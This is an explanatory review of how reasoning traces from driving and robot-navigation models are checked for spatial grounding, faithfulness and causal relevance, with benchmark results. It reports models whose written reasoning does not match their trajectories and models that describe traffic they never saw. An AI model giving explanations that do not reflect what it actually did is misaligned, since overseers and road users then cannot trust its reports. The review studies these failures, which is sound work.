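# Verifying how AI reasons about space, cause and safety in driving and robot navigation

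## What is checked when a model drives or navigates

Verifying physical reasoning means checking the explanations that driving and navigation models write before they move. Given a view of a road or a room, such a model writes a sentence or two about what matters there and what to do about it, then outputs a path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 130 methods that give a driving model some intermediate reasoning step. The earliest dates from 2023, and growth sped up after 2025. Most put the reasoning into words, which people can read and developers use to train the models, to test them and, experimentally, to raise an alarm while a vehicle is moving. Each of these uses requires a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

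### What the models take in and put out

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It can look at a photograph of a junction and answer in words whether the car may proceed, but another system has to do the driving. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the same kinds of input and produces a movement, often with written reasoning before or alongside it, called the reasoning trace. For a car, the movement is usually a trajectory, which is a list of planned future positions. A policy is whatever model decides what the car or robot does, and the policies discussed here are mostly VLAs.

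*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a driving VLA of the same name from the chip company NVIDIA. The model takes in two seconds of camera video, a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, a route instruction. It first writes its trace, then predicts the car's path as 64 positions, each with a heading, spaced a tenth of a second apart and covering a little over six seconds. The component that produces the path receives both the trace and the images, so the text can influence the path but is not guaranteed to.

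Writing out reasoning also takes time. On NVIDIA's test hardware, about 40 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each plan. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller successor with 2 billion parameters, writes reasoning only when a situation calls for it, so it may leave no trace to check on routine stretches of road. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), this smaller model goes from camera pixels to trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds on an in-car computer.

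For indoor robots, the standard research task is vision-and-language navigation. A person gives an instruction such as "go down the hall, turn left after the bookcase and stop by the fridge", and the robot has to carry it out in a building it may never have seen. *FutureNav* (2026) describes a typical policy, which takes the instruction and all the camera frames so far and outputs one of four actions (move forward, turn left, turn right or stop). Other policies output positions, as driving models do. NVIDIA (2026) released a version of Alpamayo 2 Edge for robots that predicts waypoints for a separate motion controller to follow.

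The car decides what to do over the next few seconds. Most of the information it needs is in view, and traffic law settles many questions of who goes first. The robot's instruction names a goal that may be several rooms away and out of sight, and the robot has no equivalent of traffic law to follow indoors. According to *GroundingVLN* (2026), it must connect the words to what the camera shows, track how much of the instruction it has completed, plan the next sub-task and carry it out. A wrong turn can look sensible for a minute or more, so whoever checks the robot may have to wait much longer than six seconds to discover the mistake.

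### Four questions about one sentence

Take an invented case. A car is moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a crosswalk 30 metres ahead. Its model writes that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so it will slow down, and outputs a trajectory that brakes evenly and stops after five seconds, 5 metres short of the crosswalk. Someone checking this output could ask:

- Is the pedestrian there?
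- Is the pedestrian the reason to slow?
- Did that reason shape the path?
- Is the path safe?

A single grade for all four questions would hide what went wrong, because the answer to any one of them can be "no" while the answers to the other three are "yes". In *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the central problem for tests of robots and vehicles is now whether they can expose the specific reasons for a failure.

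Suppose the trace adds that the pedestrian is coming from the left, when the person is in fact stepping off the right-hand kerb. Braking is still correct, the person is still the reason for it, the model did brake because of what it wrote, and the car stops in time. Only the location is wrong. The technical name for what is missing is spatial grounding, the correct tie between a model's words and the objects, positions and distances in the scene. The mistake is harmless here, but a model that next decided to steer around the pedestrian would steer the wrong way. (An entirely empty crosswalk would be a messier case, because a pedestrian who does not exist cannot be a reason to slow either.)

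In another case, the pedestrian is exactly where the trace puts them, but on the crosswalk over a side street that the car will not enter. The car has to stop for a red light, but the model stops because of the pedestrian. The description is true, the path follows from it and nobody is in danger, but the pedestrian lacks causal relevance because the right action would be the same without them. The model might therefore fail to stop at the same red light when no pedestrian is there. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scene, in which a car proceeds on a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crosswalk. The pedestrian is visible and could soon matter, but at that moment the light explains the car's motion.

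In another version, the pedestrian is there, crossing in front of the car, and is the right reason to slow, and the car stops safely. But this model brakes before every crosswalk, and it produces the same trajectory when its sentence is replaced with "the road is clear". Its trace therefore lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the movement. A trace can also disagree with the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the direction named in a trace, left or right, with the side on which the trajectory from the same output ended, and found that the stated direction did not reliably predict the path.

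Finally, the model may detect the pedestrian, give the right reason for slowing, and slow because of that reason, but still not brake hard enough. If the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, it reaches the crosswalk after 3.7 seconds, still travelling at about 23 km/h. This path is consistent with the model's text, which said only that the car would slow down.

Something close to these separations shows up in real output. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of trace and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter driving VLA, running in a simulator. They first judged each trace without using the trajectory, and accepted it only if its claims matched the scene, its manoeuvre was safe and its logic held together. Fifty traces failed, 43 of them at least partly because they misdescribed the scene. For the 100 that passed, the researchers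 then asked whether the trajectory performed the stated manoeuvre and whether it was safe:

| | Path matches the text | Path departs from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 72 | 19 |
| Unsafe path | 2 | 7 |

Paths that departed from the text were more often unsafe, but 19 departed and stayed safe, and two unsafe paths followed an acceptable text. These counts need some care because a single annotator labelled most of the pairs, and because Yu and colleagues picked scenes for variety, so the rates describe their collection and not ordinary driving. A match between text and path is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that brakes at every crosswalk would match its text whenever a pedestrian was there.

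Much the same questions apply to the robot. Suppose it writes that it will turn left because the doorway on the left leads to the kitchen. We can ask whether there is a doorway on the left, whether it is the right reason to turn, whether the robot turned for that reason, and whether there is a glass table in the way. The second question is harder to answer for the robot than for the car, because the kitchen may not be visible yet.

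### Average displacement error

The most common number in this literature answers none of the four. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between corresponding points of two trajectories, usually the model's and the one that a human driver took in a recording. For *N* points, with the model's positions marked by a hat,

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_i-x_i)^2+(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}$$

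Say that the human driver at the crosswalk braked exactly as in the example and stopped after 25 metres. One model brakes harder and stops after 20. Another copies the driver's braking but drifts a metre to the right, where a cyclist is riding alongside. With one point per second, the distances from the recorded path are these:

| Time | Recorded position | Early stop: distance from recording | Drift to the right: distance from recording |
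|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 3 s | 21 m | 2.25 m | 1 m |
| 4 s | 24 m | 4 m | 1 m |
| 5 s | 25 m | 5 m | 1 m |
| ADE | | 2.5 m | 0.9 m |

The path that hits the cyclist scores far better than the one that stops early and harms nobody. Tang and colleagues list the measure's penalty for safe alternatives to what the recorded driver did as its main limitation. They also note that definitions and time horizons vary between papers.

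As for the other three questions, the ADE formula uses only positions, so a path gets the same score whether the model writes about a pedestrian, a red light or the weather. ADE also doesn't show whether the trace shaped the path, because that requires comparing the model's path with the path it would have produced from a different trace. To test whether trajectory accuracy is at least associated with understanding, Chembu and colleagues compared it with accuracy on causal questions and found no statistical correlation across models.

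A variant called minADE is even more lenient, because the model produces several trajectories, often six, and only the one closest to the recording counts. In *VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the starting policy has an ADE of 2.139 metres and a minADE of 1.049 metres over six samples, so a reader who confuses the two will think the model is about twice as accurate as it is. ADE is still useful because it is easy to compute and repeatable, and a very large value usually means something is wrong.

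ADE is used in open-loop testing, which scores a model against a recording that the model cannot affect. In closed-loop testing, on a road or in a simulator, the model's actions change what happens next. Good open-loop results do not guarantee good closed-loop results, as the later section on simulators discusses.

### What a verifier is for

A verifier is any procedure that scores a model's output as right or wrong, or as better or worse. Examples include ADE, a rule that flags collisions, a person with a checklist, and a judge, which is another AI model that looks at the scene and grades the trace. Developers use verifiers for several purposes, and a verifier that is good enough for one may fail at another.

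The simplest use of a verifier is to compare models. Random mistakes are tolerable here because they average out over thousands of scenes, but a bias towards one model's style of writing is not. A developer can also have the policy produce several candidate outputs for one scene and let the verifier choose. Mistakes no longer average out in that case, so the verifier has to rank these particular candidates correctly, and quickly if the car is waiting. During operation, the verifier can serve as an alarm, and false alarms then become a concern. The best monitor that Yu and colleagues built checks whether the path does what the text proposed, using a lane map and the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as judge. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths in the table above, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe paths it missed were the two that matched their text, so a check of text against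 path cannot be expected to catch them.

The remaining use is training, which places the greatest demands on a verifier. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own outputs instead of copying correct examples. In the method in *Alpamayo-R1*, the policy produces a group of outputs for one scene, each a trace with a trajectory, and the verifier scores every one. Suppose four outputs for the crosswalk get 5, 4, 2 and 1. The average is 3, so their advantages (score minus average) are +2, +1, −1 and −2. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters to make the outputs with high advantages more likely relative to the others, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Over many scenes, the average score rises. Because the procedure uses only the score, it strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the developers wanted it.

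In one experiment, NVIDIA trained a 0.5-billion-parameter version of its model with different combinations of rewards. A large AI model gave each trace a reasoning grade from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. Consistency is the share of outputs in which a rule-based check found that the trace and path agreed. A close encounter is a near approach to another road user.

| Rewards used in training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | ADE | Close encounters |
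|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone produced much better explanations, but they agreed less often with the car's path. The slight rise in ADE means little by itself, for the reasons above, and close encounters fell a little. The fall in consistency is more serious because the reasoning grade doesn't reflect it. Two of the trained models share a grade of 4.5, but trace and path agree about half the time in one and 85% of the time in the other. The grade doesn't reflect safety either. Close encounters dropped from 6.2% to 3.7% only when the researchers rewarded safety directly, and the reasoning grade fell by a tenth of a point.

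## Spatial grounding: whether the words match the scene

Most of the reasoning traces that Yu and colleagues rejected misdescribed the scene. A person can find such errors by comparing a sentence with the video, but this is slow across thousands of scenes. Researchers therefore mostly test spatial grounding by showing a model pictures, asking where something is or how far away it is, and checking the response against a known answer. A good score means that a model can describe the scene when asked, but the model may still misdescribe an object in a trace, where nobody asked about it.

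### The parts of grounding and how to score them

To describe the pedestrian at the crosswalk accurately, a model has to pick out the right person, judge the distance, say "left" or "right" from the correct viewpoint, and recognise the same person in the next camera's view or the next frame. Models can be good at one of these skills and poor at another, so researchers score each skill separately.

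To check that a model has picked out the right object, a tester can ask it for a point on that object in the image. The point scores 1 if it falls inside the object's mask (the set of pixels that show the object) and 0 if it falls outside. Suppose the pedestrian appears between columns 900 and 940 and rows 400 and 520. The point (920, 450), on the person's chest, scores 1, while (870, 450), on a lamp post beside them, scores 0. Developers also use this score as a training reward.

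A stricter test asks for a box and measures its overlap with the mask. For a box *B* and a mask *M*, the intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap M|}{|B\cup M|}$$

or the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either. The tightest box around this pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 120 high, which makes 4,800 pixels. If the person fills 2,880 of them, even this box scores only 0.6, because its corners contain road.

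For distances and sizes, the usual measure is relative error:

$$\text{relative error}=\frac{|\text{estimate}-\text{truth}|}{\text{truth}}$$

If a pedestrian is 30 metres away and the model writes 25, the relative error is 5/30, or 17%. An answer of 35 metres has the same relative error but is more dangerous, because a car that overestimates the distance will brake too late. VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos of rooms, scores each answer by the fraction of ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, that its relative error stays under. An error of 17% is under seven of them, so it scores 0.7. Other tests report the root mean square error in metres, which gives large errors extra weight. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 14 metres have a mean of 5 metres but a root mean square of 7.2 metres.

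The correct description of where something is can depend on the viewpoint. If the robot faces south in a corridor and the kitchen doorway is on its left, the doorway is on the right for a person walking towards the robot, and to the east on the map. A model that confuses these descriptions will turn the wrong way. Testers usually check this with multiple-choice questions and report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A model that always answers from the camera's viewpoint gets one of these three questions right, or 33%. If the tester gives credit only when all three answers are right, the model scores zero. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on single questions and 1.6% on groups of three.

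Tracking matters because a car's cameras overlap and objects pass from one view to the next. If the front camera shows three pedestrians and the front-right camera shows two, with one person visible in both, there are four people in total. A model that simply adds the two counts will report five, a relative error of 25%. A finer check is to mark a point on an object in one picture and ask the model to find it in another, or to say that it is not visible. If the true position is (410, 220) and the model answers (440, 260), the error is 50 pixels. The same check works for two frames from one camera.

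### Naming objects and placing them

Models identify what is on the road much more reliably than they locate it. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving test built from 3,847 hours of online video filmed in 63 countries and regions. The benchmark, ScenePilot-Bench, converts every measure so that higher is better. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 200,000 examples from their own collection.

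| | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on ScenePilot data |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| Naming the type of road user | 91.8 | 86.2 |
| Distance from the car | 57.6 | 88.0 |
| Direction from the car | 25.8 | 73.7 |
| Distance between two objects | 19.4 | 52.6 |
| Direction from one object to another | 23.9 | 55.8 |

The small trained model appears far better at geometry. But online videos come without measured distances, so the "true" positions are estimates that another model computed from the pictures. The trained model learned from estimates made by the same pipeline, so it may have learned the pipeline's systematic errors along with the geometry. The low direction scores may also overstate how serious the errors are. If a measure divides the error by the true angle, an answer of 4 degrees for an object at 2 degrees counts as a 100% error, although the miss would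 hardly matter on the road.

Ego3D-Bench has firmer ground truth because it uses driving datasets (nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse) that supply annotated 3D boxes for the objects. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,600 questions about these datasets, with each scene shown from five to seven cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had a root mean square error of 10.7 metres on the distance from the car to an object and 28.6 metres on the distance between two objects. An estimate that was off by 10 metres would be useless for the crosswalk, where the whole distance is 30 metres. People scored only 57% on multiple-choice questions about the distance between two objects, compared with 26% for chance.

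A similar split appears in robot tasks at the scale of a tabletop. *Embodied3DBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 21,000 questions generated in a simulator, where every position is known exactly. Answers were scored from 0 to 100, based on overlap for boxes, distance for points and angle for directions of motion. GPT-5 scored 88.7 on spatial relations between two objects, such as which is on the left, but 8.7 on drawing a 3D box around an object. On the wider group of tasks that includes such boxes, people scored 46.6 and GPT-5 scored 31.7, so reading metric positions off a picture is hard for people too.

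Models can also learn this, at least in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 1.3 million more questions from the same generator. Its average on the 3D tasks rose from 40.1 to 72.5, above the human score of 61.2. Both the training and the test used simulated scenes from one source, so the result doesn't show that the model would outperform people on real scenes.

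*EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can mark what a text describes in a picture and, for some tasks, count objects or trace a walkable path. Each of its 6,661 examples has a picture, a description and a mask that annotators corrected by hand. Of the 89 models tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 54.8 and 54.7 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 50.2. Models built specially for robots did worse (RoboBrain2-32B, for example, scored 39.3), which Shan and colleagues attribute mainly to their smaller size.

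Part of the gap to 100 comes from the scoring, which compares the models' boxes with masks, so even a tight box around an irregular object scores below 100, as it did for the pedestrian. The counting results are stronger evidence of a real weakness. When exactly one object matched the description, models counted nearly as well as people, but accuracy dropped sharply when there were several matches or none. Having to draw boxes doesn't explain the errors, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.5 when it had to count and draw and 67.0 when it only had to count. The "none" case matters for driving because "no pedestrians ahead" in a trace is a claim that nothing in the picture matches. Shan and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, in which a description nearly always has exactly one match.

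### Changing viewpoint and combining cameras

Questions that require another viewpoint produce some of the widest gaps between models and people. In Ego3D-Bench, people correctly answered every question about where an object lies from another object's perspective, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got 49% right, against 24% by chance. The more recent *FRAMEEVIDENCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) groups three questions about the same two objects in the same pictures. One uses the camera's viewpoint, one uses a named object's viewpoint and one uses a fixed axis of the scene. At least two of the three answers differ, so a model can't get a whole group right by repeating one answer. GPT-5.6 got at best five of 48 groups completely right, and Claude Fable 5.1 got three. One person answered 98% of a sample of the individual questions correctly.

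These two models may be able to do better. Luo and colleagues asked the questions in Chinese, ran GPT-5.6 at low reasoning effort, and limited Claude to 32 tokens of output, which left little room to reason. In EPIC-Bench, models that reasoned at length before answering generally beat their ordinary versions. The result is therefore best read as a measure of quick answers, which are still relevant to a car that has a tenth of a second for each plan.

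Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested extreme changes of viewpoint in *CVSBench*, which has 3,297 groups of paired satellite and street-level images. A typical task shows the model one view and asks about something clearly visible only in the other. They also trained a model to reason in words about the missing view, which raised accuracy only slightly, by about 1.75% on one part of the benchmark and 0.4% on the other. Giving the model a generated overhead picture raised accuracy on the first part by 3.3%, which is still a small gain.

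Models also make errors when they have to combine views from several cameras. *CrossView* (2026), a benchmark that covers driving, surveillance and robotics, found models especially weak at counting across cameras and at choosing the most informative camera, and larger models had the problem too. A finding from *ViewFusion* (2026) may explain why. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often started to solve the problem before they had processed all the images, or relied on a single image and treated the rest as incidental. Models could easily learn to do this if most training questions can be answered from one view.

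Several methods do the geometry outside the language model. Gholami and colleagues used one tool to find the objects mentioned in a question and another to estimate their depth, then converted the results to coordinates centred on the car and gave them to the model as text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error on distances between objects fell from 28.6 to 7.8 metres, and its accuracy on the other-perspective questions rose from 49% to 67%. *Seek-and-View Reasoning for Multi-View Spatial Understanding* (2026) proposes generating a new picture from a viewpoint at which the answer is directly visible. In Embodied3DBench, extra views raised GPT-5's scores on 3D tasks by only 0.2 to 2.7 points. The large gain in Ego3D-Bench suggests that the older models lacked usable coordinates more than the ability to reason with them. However, any mistake by the depth tool passes into the text the model receives.

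*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which describes a driving model from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a reason why training on text alone might leave this gap. "There is a car ahead on the left" is a correct answer for many arrangements of cars, so a model can learn to produce it without representing any one arrangement precisely. The Qwen team added a component that reads the model's internal features and outputs 3D boxes. Training only that component, with the rest of the model frozen, gave limited results, while training everything together worked much better. Such a component lets researchers inspect the model's 3D information, but it cannot show that the model's sentences draw on the same information.

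Tracking over time has had less attention in these question sets. *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) extended a test from Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) from 400 questions to 1,766. The best model tested, the open Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 83.4% overall and 80.7% on spatial questions but only 46.7% on questions about the order of events. Every model's score in that last category is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that it had only 15 questions and that Qwen3-VL-32B got seven right. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the model has trouble ordering events.

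Some evidence links better answers to better movement. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between scores on its 6,052 questions and robots' success at handling objects. Zhang and colleagues built two robot policies with different VLMs, and the one with the higher-scoring VLM learned faster and succeeded more often. Because they compared only two VLMs, another difference between the models could be the cause.

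### Whether a right answer needed the picture

A correct answer shows grounding only if the model got it from the scene, and lucky guesses are the simplest exception. Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIALAB*, put the same 1,400 questions about cluttered real photographs in two formats. With four options to choose from, GPT-5-mini got 54.3% right. When it had to write the answer itself, it got 40.9%. Suppose that it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest:

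$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}=0.543\quad\Rightarrow\quad k\approx 0.39$$

So guessing alone could explain the whole difference. It cannot explain the full drop in people's scores, which fell from 87.6% to 64.9% when the same formula predicts a drop only to 83%. Writing the answer must be harder for some other reason, perhaps because the options show what kind of answer is wanted.

A more direct test is to remove the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They tested 12 models with clean images, with images damaged in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or lost frames, and with no image at all. Models often scored about as well without the image as with it. They wrote fluent descriptions of traffic they had not seen, and automatic graders, including GPT-based ones, often failed to penalize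 these descriptions. When the image was damaged, the models mentioned it only when asked.

The test does not establish whether the models ignore the camera. In DriveLM, the dataset Xie and colleagues started from, the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next move was "going straight". A model can score over 70% without using the images by always giving that answer, and one that uses them carefully will also give it most of the time. Equal scores therefore show that the questions do not distinguish between the two. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but they also favoured questions that GPT-4o could already interpret correctly, which makes the set a less neutral test of other models. They tested models from 2024, and later ones may behave differently. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes newer tests with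 20 kinds of disturbance, and methods that reduce a model's reliance on likely wording while it generates its answer.

Removing the image shows how well a model can already guess, but not how much better it could guess after training. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this improvement on VSI-Bench in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divided the benchmark's 5,130 questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. Training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7, even though it never saw a video. The model could learn to guess because the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2" and objects such as dishwashers hardly vary in size.

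This matters because developers often train on data that resemble the test. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, which takes video, on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. Most of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning therefore didn't depend on seeing the video. The Qwen driving model learned from the training portions of 24 public driving datasets, including SURDS, a set of spatial questions about road scenes. Good scores on the matching test portions would be open to the same doubt unless someone also ran the test without images.

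Using prior knowledge is sometimes legitimate, though. People judge distance partly by knowing how tall a person is, and the tool that Gholami and colleagues built does the same by assuming a height of 1.7 metres. The usual size of a refrigerator is also a sensible starting point for measuring one. Relying on prior knowledge becomes a failure of grounding when the answer stays the same although the scene has changed, as the assumed height would if the pedestrian were a child.

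### Do better questions repair the problem?

A benchmark's defenders can reply that these are faults in particular questions, which better questions would remove. Brown and colleagues tried this. They wrote filters for each question type and deleted the 2,768 questions that were easiest to answer from text statistics, a little over half of the benchmark. These are LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions:

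| | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original questions, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Filtered questions, before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Filtered questions, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The filter helped. Seeing the video raised the trained model's score by 16.7 points after filtering, up from 12.4, while deleting the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4 on average. But training still raised the score without video from 20.3 to 32.0, so some patterns that can be learned without the video remain. The gain from video also grew by a large amount for only two of the models tested, the ones that started with the highest scores without video. The filter also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction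 and 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Another approach is to ask the model where its evidence is. In *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave models six simultaneous camera views of a driving scene and asked them to answer a question and name the view that holds the evidence. The 122 questions cover why something happened, what would have happened otherwise and what a road user intends to do. The table shows multiple-choice results.

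| | Right camera | Right answer when given the right camera's image | Both right, from all six views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 89.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6% | 78.7% | 8.4% |

For each model, the last column is close to the product of the other two (for Claude, 0.826 × 0.893 = 0.738). We would expect this if a model that finds the right camera then answers as well as it does when given the correct image. Finding the camera is therefore the main obstacle, and some models chose the front camera too often. Scoring only the answers would give Qwen2.5-VL-7B credit for answers whose source it could rarely identify.

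Naming the right camera is weaker evidence of grounding than using its picture, because a model can sometimes guess the camera from the question. If a question mentions a vehicle approaching from behind on the left, for example, the wording points to the rear-left camera. A stronger test is to change the pictures and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. In the second half of their benchmark, Luo and colleagues started with sets of two to four pictures that together are just enough to answer a question. They then either removed a necessary picture, which makes "insufficient information" the right answer, or added an irrelevant one, which should leave the answer unchanged. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly both before and after the change. GPT-5.6 got at best 11 of 48 pairs right when a picture was removed and 23 of 48 when one was added.

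Scoring questions in pairs defeats some shortcuts that raise ordinary accuracy. A simple rule based only on the number of pictures and the position of the "insufficient information" option gets 37.5% of these questions right when they are scored singly, which is better than guessing, but it gets only three of the 48 removal pairs and one of the addition pairs right. Pairs also reveal behavior that accuracy hides. With no pictures, GPT-5.6 answered "insufficient information" to every one of these questions. That is a sensible response when the picture is missing, but it matches the original answer key a third of the time, so comparing accuracy with and without images understates how much the model uses them.

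The removal test also has a flaw. Many questions refer to a picture by its number, and in 36 of the 48 groups the deleted picture was the one the question referred to. "The first image" then refers to a different picture or to none, so a model might answer "insufficient information" because the question no longer fits the remaining pictures, without detecting what evidence is missing. Most of GPT-5.6's successes were in those groups.

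Training on this kind of question did not fix the weakness. After Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their training groups, its accuracy on single questions rose from about 29% to 36%, which on its own would look like an improvement in spatial reasoning. But the model kept its correct answer after an irrelevant picture was added in only six of 48 groups, down from 22 before training.

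## Causal reasoning: which parts of a scene explain the right action

A trace can place every object correctly and still give the wrong reason for the car's movement. For example, a lorry on a parallel road may fill most of the left-hand view but have no causal relevance, while a red light 80 metres ahead covers only a few dozen pixels but is the only reason to brake. Large, near and moving objects often matter on the road, so a model that always names the most striking object will be right often enough to look competent.

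Causal relevance is also harder to check than position. A laser scanner can measure how far away a pedestrian is, but no sensor records what the car would have done if the pedestrian had not been there.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, each of which needs information that the level below cannot supply. Take a car that drives through a junction on a green light:

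| Level | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do cars go when the light is green? | $P(\text{go}\mid\text{green})$ |
| Intervention | If the light turned red now, would the car go? | $P(\text{go}\mid do(\text{red}))$ |
| Counterfactual | The light was green and the car went. Would it have gone if the light had been red? | $P(\text{go}_{\text{red}}\mid\text{green},\text{went})$ |

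The *do* marks a change that someone makes from outside, rather than one they only observe. The difference matters when our car waits beside another at a red light. When the other car is standing still, ours usually is too, so the association is strong. But towing the other car away would not make ours move, because both are stopped for the light. A model trained only on recordings could easily learn to give the other car as the reason ours is stopped.

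Counterfactual questions also depend on what actually happened. In one question from CausalDriveBench, the driving benchmark by Chembu and colleagues, a car goes straight at moderate speed past a truck parked on the other side of the road. The question asks whether the car could have kept going without steering if the truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre line. The answer depends on this car's speed and clearance. CausalDriveBench rejects an easier version in which the truck pulls fully into the car's lane, because any driver would brake for that. If a question can be answered without knowing what the car did, the benchmark labels it an intervention question, even if its wording sounds counterfactual. It also adds a level below Pearl's three, called discovery, which asks the model to identify the causes.

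### Active, dormant and distractor elements

CausalDriveBench gives every visible element one of three labels. An element *X* is active if the car would be moving differently now had *X* been absent for the past two seconds:

$$\text{active}(X)\iff S(\text{scene})\neq S(\text{scene without }X)$$

Here *S* is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. An element is dormant if it is not active but could become active within half a second through one realistic step of its own. Any other inactive element is a distractor.

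The researchers' example of the green light and the pedestrian beside the crosswalk also contains a car parked on the right shoulder.

| Element | If it were absent or different | If it took one realistic step | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | If it were red, the car would stop | | Active |
| Pedestrian | If absent, the car would drive the same way | Steps into the crosswalk, so the car brakes | Dormant |
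| Parked car | If absent, the car would drive the same way | None that counts | Distractor |

Changing the traffic light's colour is a clearer test than removing the light, because a careful driver might slow down at a junction with no light for reasons unrelated to colour.

The labels depend on details of the scene and on the car's planned route. The pedestrian counts as dormant only if they show some intention to cross, for example by facing the road and moving towards it. Someone standing still with their back to the crosswalk is a distractor. The parked car becomes active if our car has shifted to the left to clear it, even when the steering wheel is straight again. A vehicle in the left lane may be dormant if our car is going straight but active if it is about to change lanes.

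Some of these rules are debatable. The benchmark does not count an opening door as a step that a parked car might take, so that possibility alone would not make the car dormant, although driving instructors teach people to watch for it. Half a second is also short. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so on a strict reading a child 4 metres from the kerb is not dormant, even though a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs five seconds to stop gently. Chembu and colleagues accept some loss of coverage because otherwise nearly every road user in view would be dormant.

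People also find "dormant" the hardest label to apply. When two annotators independently labelled 50 moments, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.63 for dormant elements, compared with 0.87 for active elements and 0.91 for distractors.

### When two causes each suffice

Suppose the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car. Either is enough to make the car stop, so it would still stop if we removed only the pedestrian or only turned the light green. If we apply the removal test literally, neither the light nor the pedestrian is active, which leaves the stop unexplained.

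The result changes if the second cause depends on the first. Replace the pedestrian with a car ahead that is waiting at the same red light:

| | Turn the light green | Remove the other cause | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light and a crossing pedestrian | Still stops | Still stops | Goes |
| Red light and a car ahead waiting for it | Goes, because the car ahead leaves too | Still stops | Goes |

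In the second row, the test selects the light and rules out the car ahead, even though the car is physically in the way. Chembu and colleagues estimate that an answer key that left out such dependencies would be wrong in about half of scenes like this.

When two causes are independent, they depart from the literal test and keep both as active. They then check whether each cause was necessary, meaning that removing it would change what the car did, and whether it was sufficient, meaning that it would have produced the same behaviour alone. With the pedestrian present, the red light is sufficient but not necessary.

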